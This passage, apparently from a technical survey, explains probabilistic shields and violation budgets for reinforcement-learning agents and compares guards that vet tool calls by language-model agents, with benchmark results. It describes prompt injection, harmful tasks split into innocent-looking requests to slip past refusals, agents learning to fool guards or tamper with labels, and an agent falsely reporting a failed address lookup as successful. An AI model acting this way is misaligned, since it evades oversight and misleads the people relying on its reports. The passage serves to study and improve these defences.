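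When the wind carries a drone north and it proposes the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the drone would have done in the south. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with a drone that is safe overall because it would have taken the detour in the south. If the shield permits the shortcut, it has to block the one in the south, and so interferes with a drone that takes the shortcut only there. Heck and colleagues prove that the same conflict can arise for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. It cannot arise for absolute shields, where the limit is 0.

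They describe two ways to cope with the missing information. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on every path it didn't take. For each choice the agent made, the shield records how much it raised the risk above the minimum, multiplied by the probability of reaching that choice. The shortcut in the north adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the shield permits it. It permits the shortcut in the south for the same reason, which brings the drone's total risk to twice the limit.

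A *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on the other paths. When the drone tries to take the northern shortcut, the shield assumes that it would also have taken the southern one, which already uses up the whole risk limit of 0.1. The shield blocks both shortcuts. The drone's run is safe, but it can't take any of the risk that the specification allows.

A violation budget removes the guesswork because the agent divides the budget before the wind decides. It might set aside 0.2 for the north and nothing for the south, since

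0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

The shield then permits the shortcut only in the north, while another agent can reserve the budget for the south. This is consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues, which covers shields that receive only the history and the agent's current choice of action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield also receives the agent's division of the budget. Every safe policy can therefore earn its full reward under the shield, as long as the designers have computed β exactly and the labels don't merge states that the policy treats differently.

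Heck and colleagues' own solution is to let the shield set how the permitted risk is divided. They start with a very cautious shield and go through the choices an agent made in recorded runs. A program adds each choice to the permitted ones if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The shield therefore permits whichever shortcut comes first in the records and blocks the other from then on. A useless choice that comes early can use up risk that would have allowed a more valuable one later.

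The program can also extend the shield during operation, but only between runs. If it did so during a run, a drone in the north would be allowed to take the shortcut, since no other choice had used up the limit. A drone in the south would be allowed to take its shortcut for the same reason. The shield would be safe after each update, but the drone's overall risk would still be 0.2. Heck and colleagues therefore block a new choice the first time the agent makes it and allow it from the next run on.

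### How shields with memory performed

Heck and colleagues compared their shields on four small models, using agents that behaved differently. The table shows two of the results for a "greedy" agent, which maximises its reward without regard to safety. In one task, the agent controls a device's power use and must not empty the battery. In the other, it flies a delivery drone past obstacles. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

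| Shield | Battery, limit 5% | Drone, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9%, all | 24.0%, all |
| Absolute | 0%, 77.1% | 0%, 20.7% |
| Memoryless, with a fixed allowance of extra risk per choice | 47.9%, all | 24.0%, all |
| With memory, built from recorded runs | 5.0%, 84.8% | 20.0%, 65.6% |
| With memory, extended between runs | 4.7%, 83.9% | 16.0%, 53.8% |
| Memoryless, but checked over the whole run | 4.4%, 84.4% | 5.4%, 23.9% |

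The shield with a fixed allowance per choice closely resembles the one Jansen and colleagues introduced. In both tasks it allowed everything the greedy agent did, including behaviour that emptied the battery almost ten times as often as the limit permits. In several other tests it was as strict as an absolute shield. The pessimistic shield was also far too strict, and the optimistic shield did no better than the fixed-allowance shield.

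The last row shows that a shield without memory can keep within a limit for the whole run. Its designers have to check the worst combination of choices it would permit, and the shield must then apply the same rule to a state however the agent reached it. This removed most of the flexibility that memory provided with the drone, but almost none with the battery. For some agents in the battery case, the memoryless shield was even more permissive than the one with memory, because information from one run applied to every other run that reached the same state.

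Because the shields had the true probabilities, these results don't cover model errors. They show that accumulated risk can be a serious problem in practice, at least when the agent chooses actions without regard to safety.

### What a budget costs

The first drawback is that the model gets larger. The budget can be any number between 0 and 1, so each state turns into infinitely many. Even if designers rounded the budget to 100 levels, a game with 602 states would grow to 60,200. The agent must also choose a budget for every possible next state, as well as an action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a rule of thumb to choose the budgets.

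The shields need modest computing resources at runtime. On a single processor core, the slowest of Heck and colleagues' shields handled about 700 decisions a second, compared with 2,700 for an absolute shield on the same task. Their shields with memory needed up to about 430 megabytes, while the absolute shields needed at most about 10 megabytes. The optimistic and pessimistic shields need to store little more than a running total.

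The agent should also receive the budget as an input. Otherwise, the shield will sometimes allow B and sometimes block it in the same state, for no reason that the agent can learn. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise require the agent to receive the memory of their shields as an input.

The survey's objection to refusing actions because of risks already survived also still applies. Suppose a rescue drone uses B early in its flight for a reward of 1, and later could earn 10 with the same action. The shield blocks it, even though the first use caused no harm. An agent that receives its budget can learn to plan for this. If there is a 30% chance of the better opportunity, saving the budget is worth 3 on average, more than the 1 from using B now. But the agent can learn to plan only for opportunities that occur often enough in training.

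Finally, the budget covers one run and resets for the next. If the limit is 1% per run, the probability of at least one violation in 50 runs can be almost 40%. Designers have to decide whether a run is a single flight, a day's work or the drone's service life. A limit of 1% over a service life allows very little risk on any one day.

### Harm that depends on the past

In the example with A and B, the state contained everything needed to calculate the probability of a violation in the next step. In other cases, whether an action is harmful depends on what happened before it. If the shield's labels and memory don't record those earlier events, the shield can't distinguish the harmful action from an identical harmless one.

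A classic example comes from financial consultancy. In "The Chinese Wall Security Policy" (1989), David Brewer and Michael Nash formalised a rule to prevent conflicts of interest. They group competing companies into classes. A consultant may begin with any company, but after reading one bank's confidential files, may not read a competing bank's. The consultant may still read an oil company's files, because oil companies belong to a different class.

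Suppose a consultant asks to read Bank B's files. The request is harmless unless the consultant has already read the files of Bank A, a competitor, in which case the shield has to refuse. A shield that receives only the current request must give the same answer in both cases. It can either block all access to bank files or let one person read the secrets of two competitors through two individually acceptable requests.

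The remedy is to record which company the consultant has chosen in each class. With five classes of four companies, each class has five possibilities (one of the four companies, or no choice yet), which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. The tank's shield uses the same technique for its wear rule.

Checking each consultant's own history may not be enough to prevent a leak. Suppose Anna has read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and Ben has read the files of Oil Company B and the same bank. Both have obeyed the rule, but if Anna copies a secret of Oil Company A into the bank's files, Ben can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule for writing, which blocks Anna from writing to the bank's files while she has access to another company's confidential information. The drawback is that a consultant with access to the confidential files of two companies can write to neither.

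In "Access Control by Tracking Shallow Execution History" (2004), Philip Fong studied how much history a monitor must record. He considered monitors that record only the *set* of actions a program has taken so far, without their order or number. These monitors can enforce fewer policies than those in Schneider's theory, which may record anything about the past, but they can still enforce several well-known policies, including the Chinese wall.

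Such a monitor can enforce "take B at most once", because it only needs to check whether B is already in the set, but it can't enforce "take B at most twice", because the set is the same after one use as after two. It also can't enforce the tank's wear rule, because once the agent has both opened and closed the valve, the set never changes again and doesn't show when the valve was last switched.

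### Privacy loss over many questions

Steps that are harmless on their own can also add up to a loss of privacy. Suppose a company answers questions about salaries only by giving totals for groups of at least 30 people. An outsider asks for the total for all 40 employees and is told 2,000,000, then asks for the total for everyone except Anna and is told 1,940,000. Both questions satisfy the rule, but the difference between the answers is Anna's salary, 60,000.

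A shield could compare each new question with the earlier ones, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and the outsider may already know some salaries. Adding random noise to the answers offers better protection. Under differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, one person's data can change the probability of any answer by at most a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.1, a single answer reveals very little about Anna.

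The protection weakens as the answers accumulate. An outsider who asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers reduces independent noise to a tenth. In the theory, this appears as a multiplication of the factors. After 20 answers, Anna's data can change the probability of what the outsider has heard by a factor of up to 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7. (A more careful calculation gives a lower figure for long series of questions, if the designers accept a tiny chance that it doesn't hold.)

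Designers can therefore set a privacy budget for the whole series. If they allow a total factor of 3, the system may answer 11 questions, because 1.1¹¹ ≈ 2.9 and 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1. It then has to stop answering, even if the twelfth question would be harmless on its own.

This resembles the violation budget, but the objection about risks already survived doesn't apply here. The danger of a risky flight is over once the drone survives it, but an outsider keeps the information they have received, so each answer permanently adds to what later ones can reveal. Starting a new run doesn't restore any privacy, so a budget that resets every month, or whenever the outsider opens a new account, doesn't limit what the outsider can learn over the long term. Two companies that hold data about the same people can also each stay within their own budgets while their combined answers exceed both.

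### Harm that the budget does not count

A violation budget counts only violations of the written specification. The formula requires a state to have a budget of 1 if the run has broken a written rule. It requires no budget if the run has caused only some other harm, so the shield treats the action that led there as using none of the budget.

The delivery drone's specification mentions only collisions with buildings, so flights over the playground use none of the violation budget. But if each flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a child, the chance of at least one injury over 1,000 flights is about 63%.

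The budget can even steer the agent towards the missing hazard. Suppose each flight through the gap between the buildings has a 0.01 probability of collision, and the designers allow a total risk of 0.05 per day. The drone can fly through the gap five times, with a total risk of 0.049. The shield then blocks the gap, and the drone flies over the playground for the rest of the day, because that route has a reward of 8 and the canal route only 6.

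## Do guards on AI agents that use software tools fail in the same ways?

Guards on AI agents can fail in all four of the ways that shields do. A guard can also misjudge an action even when it has all the information it needs. A shield with a correct specification, model and labels never does this, because its decisions follow from a proof.

An AI agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as to open a file, run a command or send an email. A guard reads each proposed call, together with some context, and returns a verdict, usually "allow" or "block", before the software carries out the call. The context may include the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the earlier calls with their results. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third verdict, "hold", which interrupts the agent when the evidence of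 danger is weak or has built up over several calls.

### Written rules and trained judges

The hot water tank's agent has only two commands, and its designers could model everything the water might do in response. A tool that runs commands on a computer accepts an unlimited number of them, and their effects depend on the computer's files and programs. Nobody can compute a winning region for such a system, so developers rely on written rules, trained models or both.

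| | Proved shield | Guard on a tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | A fixed list | Any text that a tool accepts |
| Environment | A model meant to cover every response | No complete model |
| Information about the state | A label from a defined set | Mostly text from the run so far |
| Basis of the decision | The winning region or a computed risk | Rules, a trained model or both |
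| Evidence of safety | A proof that depends on its premises | Error rates on test cases |

Some guards stay close to the original idea of a shield. Lin and colleagues mention ShieldAgent, which checks runs against temporal rules derived from written policies, and SafetyDrift and ProbGuard, which estimate the probability of a future violation from a small set of hand-designed states. A probabilistic shield makes a similar calculation, but here the designers have to sort emails, files and commands into a few categories, and the estimate is only as good as those categories.

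Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes a guard that relies mainly on written rules. It processes a call as follows:

1. A program rewrites disguised commands in plain form, without running them.
2. It compares the call with 42 text patterns that indicate risk and with 170 rules, each of which has its own verdict.
3. The most severe matching rule determines the verdict, which is to allow the call, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.
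4. Another program checks whether the call completes a known dangerous sequence.
5. If the developers have switched this option on, a language model judges unclear cases.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a fairly small language model, with 4 billion parameters, to check every tool call. The model reads the request, the tool descriptions, the history and the proposed call, then classifies the call as safe or unsafe and names the type of risk.

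Yang compared several kinds of guard on 300 test actions. In the table, a missed action is one the guard should have blocked but allowed or only warned about. A false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a safe action.

| Guard | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 88.4% | 0% | 0.05 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, a framework for chatbots | 0% | 96.2% | 3,558 ms |
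| DeepSeek-V3, a general language model | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1,345 ms |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.72 ms |
| AgentTrust with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1,461 ms |

These results are good evidence about speed but weaker evidence about accuracy, because Yang both wrote the rules and decided which verdicts were correct. Even if the error rates held in practice, most alarms would be false if dangerous calls were rare. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the rules would catch about 0.95 dangerous calls and raise about 23 false alarms per 1,000 calls, so only about 4% of the alarms would be genuine. In a run of 24 harmless calls, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 43% if the errors were independent.

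### Actions that no rule covers

AgentTrust allows an action by default if no rule matches it and no pattern indicates risk. It therefore has the same weakness as a shield whose specification omits a hazard. Users can change the default to review, which turns the rules into something like an allowlist, but a person then has to examine every harmless action that nobody anticipated.

The guard's development shows how hard it is to tell whether a set of rules is complete. An early version with 22 rules judged 44.3% of the 300 test actions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with 68 rules and 97.7% with 86, but was 97.0% after Yang nearly doubled the number of rules to 170. That last figure drops to 95.0% without four extra rules that match invented website names in the test. When a guard already judges nearly every test action correctly, the test can't show how much additional rules help with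 other actions.

Yang therefore assembled another 630 actions. When one revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the action in the test. The rules alone now give the right verdict on 95.4% of this set, but that mostly measures how well they cover gaps already found. Yang says it doesn't measure performance on new cases.

A learned judge can respond to an action that nobody has listed. Adding one, DeepSeek-V3, to the rules reduced the share of missed actions in the larger set from 6.4% to 0.3%, but raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%. This tradeoff is probably good for an agent that can do irreversible damage, though a programmer who has to deal with every interruption may prefer the rules alone.

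Learned judges still depend on what their developers taught them to look for. Zheng and colleagues tested several models designed to detect harmful text, including Meta's Llama Guard 3. On ATBench, a collection of recorded agent runs, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of only 16.4 out of 100. F1 is high only if a guard finds most of the dangerous cases and most of its alarms are genuine. A tool call that deletes the wrong file may contain no offensive or threatening words.

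In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a version of their guard on only two sources of risk: malicious requests from users and instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. On the other six sources, it was right in 74.9% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a version trained on all eight and 49.6% for the same language model without this training. The training therefore carried over to unfamiliar risks, although the guard was still wrong about a quarter of the time. All eight sources come from ATBench's classification, which the researchers also followed when generating their training data, so hazards outside it might be harder to recognise.

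### Tools and permissions that differ from what was assumed

A command that deletes a database may be routine on a test system and disastrous on the live one. To judge it, a guard needs to know what the tool is connected to and what the agent's account may do. Yang found that DeepSeek-V3 often objected to ordinary operations, such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about the project's policies or each server's role. But if a company started using a server called "staging" for its customers, a guard that relied on the name would allow dangerous commands there.

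Permissions can change too. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to edit a shared document with a read-only account. The attempt fails harmlessly. If an administrator later gives the account permission to edit, the same call changes the document. A guard whose rules assumed a read-only account would then be relying on an outdated assumption, like the tank's shield after the faster pump was installed.

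The alarm thresholds of learned guards also rest on assumptions about the environment. DreamGuard gives each call a risk score. To set a threshold, Lin and colleagues record the highest score in each of a collection of safe runs and choose a value that only a set share of these runs reach. As with other conformal methods, that share predicts the false alarm rate only if later runs resemble those used to set the threshold.

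Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which risk builds up over several steps. They then applied it, with the same thresholds, to three sets of runs that used other tools and in which the dangers were usually more immediate.

| Test set | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs interrupted | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (separate test runs) | 96.3% | 3.7% | 27 ms |
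| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 16 ms |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 23 ms |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 34 ms |

The false-alarm rate was eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift, but the SafetyDrift figure is uncertain. All the false-alarm rates published for SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test had only 27 safe runs and that DreamGuard interrupted one of them. If so, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

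DreamGuard still carried over better between benchmarks than TRACES, another guard that tracks risk over a whole run. TRACES caught 96.3% of the unsafe runs on SafetyDrift but only 16.2% on Agent Security Bench. On AgentDojo, however, AgentDoG-1.5 caught almost as many unsafe runs as DreamGuard (76.6%) and interrupted only 19.6% of the safe ones, but it delayed each call by more than a second.

Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the thresholds with data from the setting where the guard will be used. Developers would need runs that someone has confirmed to be safe, and new ones after any major change to the tools.

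A guard may also learn to flag a particular tool instead of harmful uses of it. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues included harmless runs in their training data that use the same tools as the unsafe ones. On one test of individual calls, this raised the guard's F1 score from 69.2 to 75.2.

### Context that the agent or an outsider wrote

Much of a guard's input is text that the agent itself or strangers wrote, in emails, documents and web pages, rather than sensor data.

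An outsider can hide instructions in such a document for the agent to follow, which security researchers call prompt injection. AgentDojo tests agents against these attacks in simulated workplaces, and AgentDyn does the same with more open-ended tasks. Zheng and colleagues used StepGuard to check the calls of an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B, an openly available language model. Attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.3% of the time on AgentDyn. The average attack success rate across both was 77.3% lower than without a guard, and the agent's completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points.

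The loss may be small partly because StepGuard checks separately whether the context contains something risky and whether the proposed call is unsafe. If an agent reads a malicious email and ignores it, the context is risky but the call can still go ahead.

These results apply to attackers who don't adjust to the guard. Zheng and colleagues say they have not tested adaptive attackers. The apple-collecting agents learned to avoid a tampering detector, which is a reason to expect worse results against such attackers.

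The agent can also mislead a guard by accident. In one run from HINTBench, a collection of agent runs without any attacker, an agent looks up the addresses of several hotels, and one lookup fails with an error message. The agent still reports that it found all the addresses, and gives one for the hotel whose lookup failed. A guard that read only this report would have no reason to doubt the address, but seeing the error message too could let it catch the mistake.

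Developers can therefore reduce this problem by sending tool results to the guard directly from the software that produced them, and by checking the agent's statements. The guard also has to judge each tool call separately from the text around it. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models wrote a refusal but issued the forbidden tool call anyway.

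An agent trained behind a guard might learn to write whatever the guard accepts, for the same reason that a shielded agent may learn to tamper with its labels. The experiments with DreamGuard and StepGuard don't test this, because the agents in them did not learn from the guards' verdicts.

### Harm spread over several calls

Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step is routine in an office, but the link lets anyone who has it read a confidential file. Creating the link would be harmless if the file were a brochure. A guard that reads only the current call can't distinguish these cases, just as a shield can't enforce the Chinese wall rule without a record of earlier requests.

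Yang's guard uses seven written sequences of actions to deal with such cases. One of them is reading sensitive data, encoding it and sending it elsewhere. A program searches the session for these steps in order and raises an alert when enough of them have occurred. This history-based policy is predictable, but it also has gaps, because the program checks the type and wording of each action without following the data. An agent that reads a password file, compresses a holiday photo and uploads the photo could trigger an alert, while the public link might not match any of the seven sequences.

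As Yang acknowledges, there is no evidence yet of how well the guard's sequences work. When Yang switched them off, no verdict changed on either set of test actions, because both sets present each action on its own. The median delay fell from 1.77 to 0.22 milliseconds, so most of the guard's running time went into a feature that these tests could not evaluate.

### A running estimate of risk

DreamGuard learns to recognise dangerous sequences from examples. It keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the run, so the time it needs per call doesn't grow with the length of the history. For every proposed call, it does the following:

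1. A neural network updates the summary and predicts what it will be after the call.
2. From this prediction, the guard calculates an immediate score, for the danger that the call itself does harm, and a build-up score, for the danger that the run is heading towards harm.
3. It averages the build-up scores in two ways, one that lets older scores fade gradually and one that uses only the last few calls.
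4. It combines the two averages with the immediate score.
5. It blocks the call if the immediate score is above one threshold, and holds it if the combined score is above another.

The combined score is 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃), where the p's are the immediate score and the two averages, and the w's are weights. Suppose all the weights are 1, the fading average gives equal weight to the new score and the old average, and the recent average covers three calls. The file-sharing run might then produce these numbers:

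| Call | Immediate score | Build-up score | Fading average | Recent average | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the file | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Move it | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Create a public link | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

With a threshold of 0.65 for the combined score, the guard would hold the third call, although none of the individual scores is above 0.6. The combined score is a little like a violation budget, but it isn't a probability of harm, doesn't limit the risk of the run, and can fall again. If the agent makes ten harmless-looking calls with a build-up score of 0 after moving the file, both averages will be practically zero by the time it creates the link, even though the file is just as confidential as before. The guard can then detect the danger only if the network's summary still contains a trace of the earlier calls.

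The training doesn't particularly encourage such a long memory. Lin and colleagues teach the network to give a build-up score of 1 to a harmful call and the call just before it, 0.51 to the call two steps before the harm, 0.26 to the call three steps before, and 0 to all earlier calls.

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful call in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps early. On ASSE-Security, it did so in only 34.8%. Early intervention isn't always an advantage, because the guard stops an agent that has done nothing wrong yet and might never have. A complete shield waits until the last moment when it can still guarantee safety. A guard can't identify that moment because it has no winning region.

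Experiments with parts of the guard removed suggest that the history is useful mainly for avoiding false alarms. These are the results on ASSE-Security:

| Version of DreamGuard | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| Without the build-up score | 83.4% | 24.9% |
| Without any summary of the run | 100% | 73.7% |
| Without the immediate score | 37.5% | 7.1% |

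Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard on a working agent based on GPT-5.1, with simulated tools and at most six steps per run. Of 48 dangerous tasks, 9 ended safely without a guard and 35 with DreamGuard. The next best guard, TS-Guard, managed 32, only three fewer. The agent completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks with either guard and 49 without one. For this test, the researchers used a calibration setting that allows false alarms in 60% of the safe calibration runs. Few harmless tasks failed, which is a further sign that the setting is a poor guide to results on other tasks.

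### Rereading the history

StepGuard's language model rereads the history before each call instead of keeping a running score, so it can use details that a short summary might lose. To teach it to use them, Zheng and colleagues generated groups of runs that are identical up to a critical decision. In one continuation the agent takes the unsafe action, in another it refuses, and in a third it finds a safe way to finish the task. The guard can't tell these apart by their topic or earlier steps, so it has to judge the action in context.

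After the first stage of training, the guard classified 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving more weight to whichever group it was judging less accurately. Accuracy fell to 86.4% on unsafe examples and rose to 78.4% on safe ones. On AgentDojo, 90.7% of legitimate tasks were completed with this weighting, compared with 85.3% under ordinary reinforcement learning, but the success rate of attacks was also higher, at 1.2% compared with 0.9%.

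Results were less favourable on AgentHarm, which includes requests for harmful tasks that take several steps. StepGuard reduced the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell by about a quarter, from 70.9% to 52.8%. On a related test of individual calls, StepGuard was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 82.2% for Llama Guard 3. No guard in the study combined low harm with high usefulness on AgentHarm, and Zheng and colleagues have not tested longer workflows.

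Rereading a long session takes a lot of computation. AgentTrust can reduce this by sending its language model only the new text and a summary of the model's previous verdict. In simulated sessions of 50 turns, this cut the text the model had to process by 87%. However, the model can then miss harm that depends on an early detail. If it overlooks a confidential file and judges the session safe, it later receives the summary of that verdict instead of the passage it overlooked.

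### Changing the agent's next choice

Dai and colleagues don't check the finished call at all. Their method, called ReDiR, influences the model while it is choosing what to do. It is meant for users who split a harmful task into several innocent-looking requests, and it relies on the fact that a model often recognises the danger if it receives the whole task at once. The training works as follows:

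1. The researchers take a conversation in which a harmful task is spread over several requests, and stop it just before the agent responds to the last one.
2. They give the same model the whole task in one plain statement and collect responses in which it safely ends the task.
3. They train an additional component to turn the original conversation into eight lists of numbers. When the model receives these numbers along with the conversation, it should end the task in the same way.
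4. They also train the component to leave the model's behaviour on harmless tasks as it was.

In use, the component recalculates the numbers before every action. Dai and colleagues compared ReDiR with two other defences. MAGE keeps a separate record of events that matter for safety and uses it to judge each call. ToolShield tests the tools beforehand and gives the agent the lessons. The table shows the results for an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B.

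| Defence | Split-up harmful tasks completed | Successful attacks on AgentDojo | Legitimate AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 20.7% | 83.5% |
| ToolShield | 54.7% | 15.5% | 80.4% |
| MAGE | 29.4% | 1.2% | 69.1% |
| ReDiR | 5.5% | 13.1% | 88.7% |

With two other models, ReDiR reduced the completion rate of split-up harmful tasks from 48.2% to 0% and from 65.8% to 7.9%. On AgentDojo, where the danger comes from injected instructions instead of the user, the improvements were much smaller for all three models. MAGE stopped more of these attacks but also blocked more legitimate work.

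The split-up tasks come from the MT-AgentRisk benchmark. Dai and colleagues trained ReDiR on 55 of its tasks, all of which involve files. The published percentages fit a total of 365 tasks, so they appear to include those 55. This overlap is less of a concern because the agents still completed fewer than 7% of the harmful tasks with eight kinds of tools absent from the training. But the benchmark's creators split up all the tasks in similar ways, and a user might split them differently.

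ReDiR needs one additional calculation per action. On harmful tasks, it can shorten running time by up to 89% because the agent stops early. It requires access to the model's internals, which many companies that use agents don't have. Shields inherited the Simplex architecture's separation between a complex component and a simple, trusted one. ReDiR lacks this separation, so if the model misreads the conversation, no independent checker examines the resulting call unless the developers also add a guard.

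### Recognising harm partway through a run

HINTBench tests whether a guard or a general language model can recognise harm that develops without an attacker. Wang and colleagues collected 596 runs with an average of 24 steps. They generated 536 of them with language models and reconstructed the other 60 from patterns found in safety audits of office agents. The 430 unsafe runs contain five kinds of mistake:

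- doing something the user did not authorise, such as booking a hotel when asked only to compare prices;
- relying on a tool or permission that isn't available;
- making a factual claim without evidence;
- skipping a necessary step, such as confirming the recipient before a bank transfer;
- losing track of what has happened, such as reporting an email as sent after the tool returned an error.

Wang and colleagues kept only the generated runs that all three human checkers accepted, then asked models to classify them as safe or unsafe. In a second test, they cut off each unsafe run after its first risky action and mixed the shortened runs with 400 incomplete safe runs. This test is closer to a guard's real task because the later consequences are not yet visible.

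Detection and false-alarm rates follow from the accuracy and F1 scores that the researchers published for the generated runs:

| Model or guard | Complete runs: unsafe caught | Complete runs: false alarms | Incomplete runs: unsafe caught | Incomplete runs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 24.3% | 40.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5% | 40.4% | 45.0% | 13.0% |
| ShieldAgent | 80.5% | 74.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
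| AgentDoG (Llama version) | 91.5% | 86.0% | 91.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.5% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

The two general models flagged most unsafe runs in hindsight but missed more than half when the run stopped at the first risky action. Both models have successors that may do better. The specialised guards were hardly useful in either test because AgentDoG flagged most runs, safe or unsafe, and Llama Guard 3 flagged very few of either kind. Wang and colleagues used these guards with their original instructions, so adapting them to the task might help. They did not test DreamGuard, StepGuard or AgentTrust.

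Finding the mistake was harder than noticing that a run had gone wrong. The general models had to identify each risky step and choose among twelve types of mistake. The best F1 score was 36.7, compared with 73.2 for people, even though an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. A guard that can't locate the mistake may stop the agent without identifying which action to undo.

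HINTBench consists of recorded runs, so it can't show what an agent would do after a guard blocked one of its calls. The agent might stop, ask the user for help, or reach the same result through calls that the guard allows.
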